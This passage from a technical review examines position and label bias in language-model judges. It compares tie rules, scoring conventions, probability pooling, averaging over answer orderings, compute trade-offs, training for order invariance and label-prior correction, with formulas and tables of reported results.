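|---|---|---|
| All four calls pick the answer shown first | 1 | preference for first place |
| All four calls pick the answer shown second | 1 | preference for second place |
| Each wording sticks to one answer, but the wordings disagree | 2 | sensitivity to wording |
| One wording follows first place, the other second place | 2 | position effect that depends on wording |

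If the calls were coin tosses, all six patterns would be equally likely, and the first would account for one tie in six. For the judge Qwen3.6-27B, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, it accounted for 905 of 929 pure ties across five collections of votes. Position therefore caused these ties. Feng, Meng and colleagues counted the patterns only after seeing the data, but the imbalance is far too large for that to matter much.

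The pattern does not show whether the judge had any preference between the answers. A judge with $q = 0$ and a judge with $q = 1$ and $b = 2$ both pick the first place every time. On 40 test items, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen's pure ties from 19.06% to 38.75% of vote groups. The log-odds model predicts such a rise, because a judge whose bias exceeds its margin ties every time once its verdicts no longer agree by chance. Nearly all of the increase came from items on which Qwen had little preference at the higher temperature. Ties rose by 36.8 points on items where its average probabilities for the correct and the wrong answer differed by at most 25 points, and by 0.7 points where it favored the correct answer by more than that. Many of Qwen's ties are therefore on pairs where it had little or no preference and position determined its choice.

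An experiment by Feng, Meng and colleagues supports the causal reading. When they added a clause favoring the second place to the prompt, Qwen's ties moved towards the second-place pattern. They had specified this test in advance, though an earlier intervention had missed its joint criterion. The other judge in their temperature experiment, Gemma4-31B-IT, tied much less often than Qwen, and its tie rate barely changed, from 6.88% to 7.81%.

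### How many winners the rule gives up

Huang and colleagues report decisiveness and accuracy for their five image judges. They measure accuracy against human preferences on the pairs where the judge named a winner.

| Judge | Winner named: one order | Lenient | Tie rule | Correct when named: one order | Lenient | Tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
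| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 85.2% | 76.7% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 81.3% | 79.4% | 87.8% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o with a scoring rubric) | 94.3% | 68.0% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.1% | 34.0% | 31.1% | 49.9% | 34.4% | 36.7% |

The tie rule made every judge less decisive, by 7 points for Gemini and 67 for Qwen3.5. It never replaces one winner with the other. Four of the judges look more accurate under it because it removes pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order, and those tend to be the hard ones. Huang and colleagues make the same point about the comparison.

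Gemini's results show why someone might prefer the lenient variant. Gemini calls more ties than the others in a single order, and the lenient variant was slightly more decisive than that because it gives some of the tied pairs a winner. The winners that only the lenient variant accepts are less reliable. If decisiveness was similar on the pairs that have a human preference, the table implies that those winners were right about 70% of the time for Gemini and 80% for GPT-5.5.

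Qwen3.5 is the odd case. Its single-order accuracy was 49.9%, as one would expect from a judge that mostly follows position. On the third of pairs where it picked the same edit in both orders, something other than order drove its verdicts, and it agreed with people only 36.7% of the time.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the tie rule on text with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Each returned "A", "B" or "tie" with its reasoning, at a temperature of 0.1. Soumik compared nine ways of querying them on 400 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 comparisons from LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. The simplest method was one call with a minimal prompt. The swap method used the same prompt with the responses in both orders and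 recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one call | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one call | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

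Agreement with the labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench and fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar. The falls for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after correction for 20 comparisons. On MT-Bench, only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was significant, and only before that correction.

A better prompt reduces the number of ties. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a tie on 32.8% of pairs under the swap method. When Soumik applied the same tie rule to a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, Claude's ties fell to 12.5% and its agreement with the human labels rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Soumik attributes the drop in ties to the longer prompt making the two verdicts agree more often. That is plausible, but the tie rates also include pairs that Claude called a tie in both orders, so some of the drop may have come from Claude picking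 a winner more often. Much of the gain in agreement came from the prompt and not from swapping, since agreement was already 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning in a single order.

### Half a point for every flip

The same rule helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt on the other because of how Soumik scores verdicts. A verdict is correct only if it matches the label exactly, so a tie is wrong whenever the label names a winner. LLMBar's labels always name a winner, and the loss in accuracy there can be calculated exactly.

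Let $c_2$ be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and $c_1$ the share that it gets right in exactly one. A single call in a random order is always right on the first group and right half the time on the second. The tie rule is right only on the first group. So

$$A_{\text{one order}} = c_2 + \tfrac12 c_1, \qquad A_{\text{tie rule}} = c_2, \qquad A_{\text{one order}} - A_{\text{tie rule}} = \tfrac12 c_1.$$

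If the judge never returns a tie itself, exactly one of its two verdicts is right on every flipped pair, and $c_1$ is the flip rate. The tie rule then loses half a point of expected accuracy on each flipped pair. If the scorer gives half a point for a tie, the tie rule also gets $c_2 + \tfrac12 c_1$, so nothing is lost.

Doubling each judge's fall in accuracy on LLMBar therefore estimates how often it was right in only one order. The estimates are about 22% of pairs for GPT-4o, 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for Llama, 8% for Claude and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They assume that the single order Soumik used was no easier or harder than the reverse. They are much larger than the same judges' position bias would suggest, which Soumik measured at 0.04 or less using pairs of identical responses. That is an easy test for a judge that is allowed to call a tie, because it can do so whenever the responses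 are identical.

On MT-Bench, people sometimes label a pair as a tie, and the tie rule makes a flip on such a pair correct. Among the flipped pairs on which each answer won once, let $t$ be the share that people labeled as ties. Judging in a single random order gets none of those ties right and half of the other pairs, so it scores $(1-t)/2$. The tie rule scores $t$, so it does better if $t$ is more than one third. The small gains on MT-Bench suggest that the judges' flips fell fairly often on pairs that people also found hard to separate, though four of the five gains are too small to distinguish from noise.

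### Lost ability or a scoring convention

The fall on LLMBar does not mean the judge has become worse at telling the answers apart. Soumik advises against swapping on benchmarks of this kind because it discards correct verdicts. By definition, the tie rule does discard every correct verdict that the judge contradicts when the answers are swapped, but it discards just as many wrong ones. Tossing a coin for each tie would bring the expected accuracy back at least to the level of one random order.

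Whether the fall matters depends on what a tie costs the person who uses the verdict. Feng, Meng and colleagues put this in a formula, with a cost of 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a correct one and $c$ for no decision:

$$L_c = P(\text{wrong}) + c \, P(\text{no decision}).$$

On a flipped pair, judging in one random order is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is $\tfrac12$, while the tie rule's loss is $c$. The tie rule is better if $c$ is below one half. Soumik's scoring sets $c = 1$, the harshest value. Giving half a point per tie sets $c = \tfrac12$, which makes the two equal. Someone who collects preference pairs for training and has plenty of them can throw the ties away, which makes $c$ small. A program that must send the user one of two drafts can't stop at a tie, so it still has to pick one at random.

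The convention can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Feng, Meng and colleagues wanted to know whether a lower temperature made Qwen's four-call votes more accurate. If a pure tie counts as no decision, accuracy fell by 1.88 points. If a fair coin settles each pure tie, accuracy rose by 7.97 points. The votes were identical in both calculations. The difference of 9.84 points is half the increase in pure ties, as the derivation above would have it:

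$$A_{\text{coin}} = A_{\text{strict}} + \tfrac12 T_{22},$$

where $T_{22}$ is the share of pure ties. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero on those 40 items, but the gap between them is (its 95% interval runs from 1.68 to 18.01 points). Wrong verdicts fell by 12.81 points and undecided votes rose by 14.69, so on the point estimates the lower temperature is the better choice unless an undecided vote costs at least 87% as much as a wrong one. The statistical support is much weaker, and extends only to costs below 16.5%.

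Replacing paraphrased instructions with instructions containing examples had a similar effect. The examples made Qwen depend more on position, and pure ties rose from 27.88% to 36.85%. Accuracy fell by 6.36 points when ties counted as no decision and by 1.88 points when a coin toss decided them.

Feng, Meng and colleagues also construct a case in which a judge becomes steadier but loses accuracy under the strict scoring. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time, averaged over the two orders, and votes twice in each order. If it has no position bias, the probability that most of its four votes are correct is 0.475. Now suppose it always picks the correct answer when that answer comes first, and 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is still 60%, and the number of correct votes varies less from one group of four to the next, but the probability of a correct majority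 falls to 0.36. If a coin toss breaks ties, accuracy instead rises from 0.648 to 0.68. The biased judge ties 64% of the time, which the strict scoring counts as errors, but every majority it produces is correct.

### Pooling before choosing a winner

A coin toss is a poor way to settle a tie if the judge had a preference that the tie rule discarded. In the worked example, the letters disagree but the average probability favors answer 1. The tie rule misses this only because it ignores the size of each preference.

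*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how much that size matters. Four judges compared answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability of each permitted verdict. One method takes the most likely verdict in each order and combines them, which amounts to the lenient tie rule. The other matches each position to the answer shown there, pools the two probability distributions, and then takes the most likely verdict. A tie scored half a point. The tests used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with verified labels, and the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which human judges unanimously picked a winner.

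With only two permitted verdicts and a short explanation before each, the accuracies were:

| Judge | RewardBench, verdict per order | RewardBench, pooled | MT-Bench, verdict per order | MT-Bench, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 63.9% | 51.5% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 69.7% | 51.5% | 75.4% |

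Because ties score half, the "verdict per order" columns also show the expected accuracy of using one random order. Pooling cannot change the verdict on a pair where the two orders agree, and it can gain at most half a point on a pair where they disagree. Mistral's gain of 22 percentage points on MT-Bench therefore means that its verdict flipped on at least 44% of the pairs. Its letter verdicts were barely better than chance, but its pooled probabilities favored the right answer about three times in four. In most of its ties, Mistral had a real preference that was smaller than its position bias.

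Allowing a third verdict, "equal", made the difference larger for Llama. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% with a verdict per order to 73.1% with pooling on RewardBench, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.1% to 88.4%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also report the mean squared error between the prediction (1 for a win, one half for a tie, 0 for a loss) and the label. Pooling raised it from 0.240 to 0.265 for Llama and from 0.099 to 0.112 for GPT-4o, because a tie has a squared error of at most 0.25, while a wrong winner has an error of 1. If a tie becomes a winner that is right with probability $a$, the accuracy changes by $a - \tfrac12$ and the squared error by $\tfrac34 - a$. Replacing a tie with a winner therefore improves both only if the winner is right more than three quarters of the time.

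The two changes add up to one quarter for each tie that pooling resolves, so we can use the published figures to estimate how many ties it resolved and how often it chose correctly. For Llama, the accuracy gain of 0.164 and the error increase of 0.025 add up to 0.189, which means that pooling settled about 76% of all pairs and chose correctly on about 72% of them. Llama's ties therefore contained a great deal of usable preference. For GPT-4o, pooling settled about 6% of pairs and chose correctly on about 55% of them, which is close to chance. These estimates assume that pooling only turned ties into winners, and the GPT-4o figures rest on small differences between rounded numbers.

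The explanation that GPT-4o wrote before its verdict probably contributed to this. Once a judge has argued for one answer, it gives the matching letter a probability close to 1, however uncertain the verdict was beforehand. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the spread of GPT-4o's verdict distribution on RewardBench was 0.002 with an explanation and 0.065 without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging two opposite, near-certain verdicts gives a probability close to one half, and the small difference from one half is little help in choosing the better answer. Without explanations, GPT-4o again flipped or tied on about 6% of pairs, but pooling then chose correctly on about 68% of them, by the same arithmetic, and raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.3%.

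The user doesn't have to turn the pooled distribution into a winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried its mean, which can lie anywhere between the two answers. For Llama, this had the same accuracy as pooling first (73.2%) and a lower squared error, which was 0.207 when they averaged the two orders after taking the mean and 0.222 when they averaged them before. Accuracy was the same either way here because a mean, unlike a letter, keeps the size of the preference in each order.

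Feng, Meng and colleagues tested TrustJudge, a published method that pools label probabilities over both orders, on 120 items they had not used before. The method raised accuracy and removed the conflicts between orders. Verdicts still varied with the wording of the instructions, and doubling the number of calls per verdict barely reduced that variation.

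## Averaging over many orderings and the price in compute

Two answers can be listed in only two orders, so averaging over both takes two calls. If a judge instead picks one of five scores from a rubric, the scores can be listed in 5! = 120 orders, and hardly anyone will pay for 120 calls per answer.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, six open-weight judges graded answers on five-point rubrics. The order of the scores varied so that each score appeared equally often in each position in the list. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B picked the positions almost evenly.

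### Which orderings to average over

| Scheme | Calls for $n$ options | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options | Orders of a five-option list sure to give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orderings | $n!$ | 6 | 120 | 3,628,800 | all 120 |
| Cyclic shifts | $n$ | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Cyclic shifts of the list and of its reverse | $2n$ | 6 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| $K$ random orderings | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ | none |

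*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* uses the $2n$ scheme. Every scheme except random sampling cancels a fixed preference for a position, but the schemes differ in how many reorderings leave the result exactly the same.

Zhang and colleagues averaged over cyclic shifts, or rotations, which change where the list starts but keep the options in the same circular order. The average over all shifts is therefore the same whichever option comes first. But five options have 4! = 24 circular orders, and each can give a different average. Including the reversed lists gives each order the same average as its mirror image, which leaves at most 12 different averages.

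Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured how much a model's answers still depend on order after cyclic averaging. They tested two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were answering questions rather than judging other models, but both tasks involve choosing from a list. Between a single order of the original list and a single order of the reversed list, the smaller model's answer changed on 41.6% of the questions and the larger model's on 27.7%. After averaging over all four shifts of each list, the answers still differed on 19.3% and 15.3% of the questions.

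Cyclic shifts also keep most adjacent options together. In ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, option B immediately follows A three times and comes first once, so any effect of A on the judge's view of B stays in the average. A Williams square, a 1949 design for experiments in which one treatment may affect the next, avoids this with the same number of orderings when the number of options is even. For four options, one such square is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, where each option appears in each position once and immediately follows every other option once.

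Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested Williams squares for judges that read a batch of items in one prompt and accept or reject each in turn. Such judges react to what came before. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of research proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding fitted statistical models to real ratings and simulated the search for the best of six items. For the simulated Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 91% of equally good items in first position and 42% in second, the squares raised the chance of finding the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points over random orders with the same compute. They made no detectable difference for the simulated Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose acceptance rate barely depended on position. Li and Ding expect the gain to shrink as batches grow, because most of the imbalance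 comes from the first position.

### What each further ordering adds

Random orderings do almost as well as balanced ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compares three ways of using ten calls per item: the ten balanced orderings, ten random orderings, and one fixed ordering ten times. It measures the correlation between the judge's average score and human ratings of stories and summaries, across twelve combinations of judge and dataset. The balanced orderings gave clearly higher correlations than the fixed one in eight combinations, by up to 0.083. Their correlations differed from those of random orderings by between −0.008 and +0.015, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero in ten combinations.

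Averaging over $K$ random orderings leaves an imbalance of about $s/\sqrt{K}$ in an option's log-odds, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the amounts that the different positions add. Gemma-3-27B had the strongest position effect of the six judges, with $s = 0.72$, so ten random orderings leave an imbalance of about 0.23. For GPT-OSS-120B, with $s = 0.15$, they leave about 0.05.

Most of the gain comes early. Three of the balanced orderings captured 70% of the gain from ten, and five captured 87%. Repeating one fixed ordering ten times captured only 8%, because the judges ran at a temperature of zero and nearly always repeated themselves. A simple rule comes close to these figures. If the error due to order falls as $1/K$, the share of the ten-call gain that $K$ calls deliver is

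$$\frac{1 - 1/K}{1 - 1/10},$$

which is 74% for three calls and 89% for five.

The rule also works fairly well for Khan and colleagues' models. Averaging four orders raised accuracy by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger, and 3.5 and 3.2 of those points came from the second order. Averaging also made the probabilities more trustworthy, cutting the typical gap between the smaller model's confidence and its accuracy from 18 points to 3. The rule fails for a model that mostly answers by position, because every option needs to appear in the place the model picks most often. When Khan and colleagues rounded the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, it chose place A 78% of the time. Averaging four orders then raised accuracy by 12.6 points, only 5.3 of which came from the second order, and accuracy was still rising at the fourth.

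A judge's ranking of answers can change even when its correlation with human ratings hardly does. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the balanced average and the fixed ordering gave different best answers out of four candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts. The range was 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has little position bias. Some of these changes may happen because averaging breaks ties. A fixed ordering at temperature zero usually gives a whole number from 1 to 5, so candidates often share the top score, while an average over ten orderings can separate them.

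If a judge rates several criteria at once, the order of the criteria matters as well as the order of the scores. It had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and moved one criterion's average by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Balancing six criteria takes 12 orderings, and combining those with ten orderings of the scores would take 120 calls. Drawing both orders at random for each call varies them together without adding calls, which is a good reason to prefer random orderings when a prompt contains several lists.

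### A second order or a second pair

A developer who compares two chatbots usually wants one number, the share of questions on which chatbot 1 wins. With $N$ judge calls, the developer can judge $N$ pairs of answers once each, choosing the order by a coin toss, or judge $N/2$ pairs in both orders. Let $X_1$ be 1 if chatbot 1's answer wins when the judge sees it first and 0 otherwise, and define $X_2$ the same way for when the judge sees it second. Both designs estimate the mean of the corresponding win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, which is $\bar p = (p_1 + p_2)/2$.

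With one random order per pair, each call is a win with probability $\bar p$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$V_{\text{one}} = \frac{\bar p (1 - \bar p)}{N}.$$

With both orders, each pair contributes $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. If $c$ is the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$, averaging over $N/2$ pairs gives

$$V_{\text{both}} = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + 2c}{2N}.$$

Subtracting and simplifying leaves

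$$V_{\text{one}} - V_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4} - c\right].$$

Judging half as many pairs in both orders is therefore more precise exactly when $c < (p_1 - p_2)^2/4$. Using both orders helps more when the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ is large, because picking one order by coin toss then adds a lot of noise. When the covariance is high, judging new pairs tends to be better, because the second verdict on a pair mostly repeats the first.

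| Judge | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $c$ | $(p_1-p_2)^2/4$ | $N \times V_{\text{one}}$ | $N \times V_{\text{both}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Never flips, chatbots evenly matched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First-place preference of 2 in log-odds, equally good answers | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.25 | 0.105 |

If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging over both orders always gives a win rate of exactly one half, which is perfectly precise but contains no information about the chatbots. If a judge picks the same answer in either order, running the second order wastes half the calls and, for a fixed number of calls, doubles the variance.

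For a judge that always names a winner, the condition becomes easier to use with the flip rate $f$. A flip means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, so $f = p_1 + p_2 - 2E[X_1X_2]$, and substituting this into the condition gives

$$f > 2\bar p(1 - \bar p).$$

If the two chatbots are evenly matched, judging each pair in both orders is more precise than judging twice as many pairs once only if the judge flips (changes its verdict when the order is swapped) on more than half of the pairs. If one chatbot wins 90% of the time, the threshold is 18%, though flips are usually rarer when one side is clearly better. Most current judges are far below these thresholds. In the position test of Lukassen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B flipped on 14.8% of its verdicts. At that rate, with evenly matched chatbots, judging both orders would give a 70% higher variance than judging twice as many pairs once.

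The developer can improve the single-order design without using more compute by showing chatbot 1 first on exactly half of the pairs. This removes the noise of the coin toss. Judging both orders is then better only if $c$ is negative, which would require a judge that decides mostly by position and favors the first place on some pairs and the second on others.

All of this assumes that new pairs are free. A fixed benchmark has no more pairs to offer, so a second order is often the only useful thing left to buy. Elsewhere, a new pair means a new question and two new answers. Suppose these cost as much as $g$ judge calls. For evenly matched chatbots, the same calculation shows that both orders give the more precise estimate for a given budget if

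$$f > \frac{1}{2 + g}.$$

At a flip rate of 14.8%, judging a pair in the second order is worthwhile once a new pair costs as much as about five judge calls. For typed decision models it is nearly always worthwhile, because the median one costs about one thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language model judge. If a new pair costs as much as one call to such a language model, $g$ is 37 and the threshold flip rate is 2.6%. The eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had flip rates of 8% to 25%, all above that threshold.

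These results apply only to win rates. If the developer needs the verdict on each pair, judging more pairs does not replace judging each pair in both orders.

### What else the calls could buy

Khan and colleagues tested a trade-off that matters to people who run models on their own machines. A model's weights take up less memory when rounded to fewer bits, and each call then reads less data. For the same amount of data, a user can run a precise model once or a coarser one in several orders. Khan and colleagues measured the cost of a call by the bytes of weights it reads and compared designs of similar cost:

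| Coarser model, several orders | One order | Cost, relative to one order | Accuracy change, smaller model | Accuracy change, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, two orders | 16 bits | 1.03 | +3.0 points | +2.8 points |
| 4 bits, two orders | 8 bits | 1.03 | −8.3 points | −2.1 points |
| 4 bits, four orders | 16 bits | 1.06 | −1.7 points | −0.7 points |

Neither change in the last row is distinguishable from zero, although averaging four orders reduced flips by 9 to 11 points. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, and no amount of averaging fixed this. Khan and colleagues conclude that a user should round to 6 bits, which caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and use any remaining budget to average up to four orders.

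The recommendation rests on two very small models and the simplest rounding method, and better methods lose less at 3 and 4 bits. It also depends heavily on how compute is measured. Software that processes all the orders of a question together reads the weights only once, so the additional orders add nothing if compute is measured by weight reads. The broader finding, that averaging helps a model with a usable preference between the options but cannot restore one it has lost, is more likely to hold elsewhere.

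Developers who rent their judges can buy a better model instead of paying for a second ordering. In Lukassen and colleagues' price list, 1,000 judgments cost \$1.50 with Qwen3.8-27B and \$1.48 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking Qwen in both orders would double its price. With one call per pair, Gemini agreed with the dataset's labels on 80% of the pairs, compared with 72% for Qwen. Averaging rarely improves accuracy that much. For the typed decision models, a second order doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain, for Tev1, was distinguishable from zero. At two to 20 cents per 1,000 judgments, the doubled price is still low, so it is worth paying just to remove the order effect.

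A better prompt can reduce position effects without additional calls. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the spread of these effects by about a third, while telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores reduced it by 1%.

Some errors remain however many calls the developer makes. Li and Ding show this for comparisons between two groups of items, such as the outputs of two methods. The usual procedure shuffles the items, averages each item's acceptance rate over many calls, and compares the group averages. Suppose the two items in one group have log-odds of acceptance of −2.5 and 1.5, and both items in the other have −0.5. Both groups have average log-odds of −0.5, but their average acceptance rates are 44.7% and 37.8%. The S-shaped logistic curve that reduced sensitivity in the averaged judge makes the more varied group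 look better here, and more calls make the wrong conclusion more certain. In Li and Ding's simulation of two groups with equal average quality and different spreads, a test at the 5% level wrongly reported a difference in 18.1% of runs with 30 batches and in 54.9% with 150. A statistical model that estimated order effects and each item's quality on the log-odds scale kept the error rate between 3.8% and 5.5%.

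Li and Ding found the same problem in real ratings. Three judges rated links that two methods had found between statistical terms. Human assessors had already preferred one method's links. From 40 batches onwards, the plain averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly favored the wrong method, while the statistical model found no clear difference. For GPT-5.4-mini, both approaches agreed with the assessors, but the statistical model needed about half as many batches. For Claude Haiku 4.5, only the statistical model agreed with them. Whether the plain average is wrong depends on the question. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average on the log-odds scale, but a developer who only wants to know which group the judge accepts more often can use the plain average.

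### A second call only on close verdicts

A judge's reported probabilities show which pairs are worth a second call, because close verdicts flip far more often than confident ones. The flip rates given earlier, 30% below a probability of 0.6 and 3% above 0.9, combine many kinds of prompt changes. For swapped answers alone, Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test of Jev in which 46% of verdicts below 0.6 flipped, but only 3 of 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

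Suppose the developer picks a threshold $t$ above one half and accepts the first verdict if its probability is at least $t$. Otherwise the judge also sees the pair in the other order, and the average of the two probabilities decides. This saves calls and loses very little of the invariance. Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability of at least $t$ in one order and is unsure in the other, so that it gives answer 1 more than $1 - t$ there. The two probabilities then sum to more than $t + (1 - t) = 1$, so their average is above one half and answer 1 wins whichever order comes first. If the judge is unsure in both orders, the average is the same whichever comes first. Provided the judge repeats its probabilities when asked again, selective calling can therefore pick a different winner from full averaging only when the judge is confident of one answer in one order and of the other answer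 in the other order.

About a quarter of the verdicts in those pooled tests had a probability below 0.7, and these included three in five of the flipped verdicts. Running the swapped order only for verdicts below 0.7 would take about 1.25 calls per pair instead of 2. At most two in five flips would remain, and probably fewer, because some confident verdicts flipped to unsure ones. These estimates assume that swapping the order affects verdicts in the same way as the other changes in the pool.

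The threshold does not carry over from one judge to another. On the same 439 questions, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.71 for Kev 4B and 0.93 for Clef, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger many more second calls for Kev. The method also saves the least money where it works best, because typed decision models report usable probabilities but cost almost nothing, while the expensive language models in the study replied in text. If a language model writes an explanation first, its probability is usually near 0 or 1, as it was for GPT-4o, and no longer identifies the close pairs.

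It may be better to use the probabilities to send the closest quarter of pairs to a stronger judge, as Lukassen and colleagues also suggest. If a typed decision model judges every pair and a language model judges one pair in four, the cost at the median prices is about $1/37 + 1/4$, or 28% of the cost of sending every pair to the language model. Any order effect of the language model would remain on those pairs unless it also saw them in both orders.

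### Moving the cost into training

Averaging requires additional calls for every verdict. Training the judge to ignore order takes more compute at the start, but each verdict then takes a single call.

The simplest method adds every training pair in both orders, with the label changed to match. The correct answer is then in place A as often as in place B, so the judge gains nothing by favoring either place. Another method, distillation, runs the averaged judge on a large set of pairs and trains a judge to reproduce its averaged probabilities in one call. With two orders and 10,000 training pairs, this takes 20,000 calls. The distilled judge saves one call per verdict, so it takes 20,000 verdicts to make up for those calls, and more to make up for the compute used in training.

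Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, object that such methods treat the orders of a pair as unrelated examples, so training does not penalize contradictory answers across orders. They start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

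Plain GRPO cannot correct a judge that always picks the first answer. All of the judge's responses earn +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Every response's reward therefore equals the average for its prompt, and training changes nothing. Zheng and colleagues instead average the rewards over both orders together. In this example that average is zero, so training reinforces picking the first answer when it is right and discourages it when it is wrong. For questions with four options, they use the four cyclic shifts and one reversed list, because the shifts alone preserve the options' cyclic order.

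They also add a reward for consistency. They match the responses to the two orders one to one, and both responses in a match earn $\lambda$ if they choose the same answer and lose $\lambda$ if they do not. The size of $\lambda$ matters. Leaving aside small rewards for length and format, the average reward per response is:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Right in both | $1 + \lambda$ |
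| Right in one | $-\lambda$ |
| Wrong in both | $-1 + \lambda$ |

If $\lambda$ is above one half, a judge scores higher for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. On pairs the judge finds hard, consistency then counts for more than getting half the verdicts right.

Zheng and colleagues trained three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. For the pairwise task, they used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They tested the models on seven benchmarks, four of them for judges, and report that the method reduced the effect of order and of answer labels more than existing methods did while keeping overall performance high. However, training doesn't guarantee exact invariance. The trained judge still answers a single prompt, so its consistency on pairs unlike those in its training data has to be measured.

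## Correcting for preferred answer labels

Some judges nearly always lean the same way when order affects their verdict, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the summary comparisons of *BayesJudge*. This lean shows up as a label prior, the probability that a model gives to a label such as "A" regardless of the answer behind it. A developer can estimate the prior once, on a small sample of pairs that need no human labels, and then use it to correct every later verdict without a second call in the reverse order.

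### Dividing by the prior

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that llama-30B, an open model, scored 68.2% on multiple-choice questions when the correct answer was always labeled A and 41.2% when it was always labeled D. They built a method, PriDe, to correct for such label preferences.

PriDe treats the probability of a label as the product of the model's prior for that label and its preference for the answer behind it, rescaled so that all labels sum to 1. The procedure has four steps:

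1. Draw a small sample of the items, such as 5%, and show each one to the model in every cyclic shift of its options (for a pair, in both orders).
2. For each sampled item, take the geometric mean of each label's probability over those orders and rescale the means to sum to 1. This is the item's own prior.
3. Average the priors of all sampled items into a single prior $\pi$.
4. For every other item, ask once, divide each label's probability by $\pi$ and rescale.

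For an item $x$, a label $\ell$ and the $n$ orders $g$, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\pi_x(\ell) \propto \Big(\prod_{g} P(\ell \mid gx)\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad \hat P(\ell \mid x) = \frac{P(\ell \mid x)/\pi(\ell)}{\sum_k P(k \mid x)/\pi(k)}.$$

Over a full set of shifts, each answer appears under each label exactly once. The product for each label therefore includes the model's preference for every answer. These preferences cancel when the means are rescaled, leaving the prior.

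Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.36 after the swap. The geometric means are 0.537 for "A" and 0.358 for "B", which rescale to a prior of 0.6 and 0.4. This prior has log-odds of 0.405, which equals the place preference $b$ from the section on averaging, half the sum of the two margins.

If the whole sample has a prior of 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", the correction works as follows on two new pairs:

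| Observed probability of A | A divided by 0.6 | B divided by 0.4 | Corrected probability of A | Verdict |
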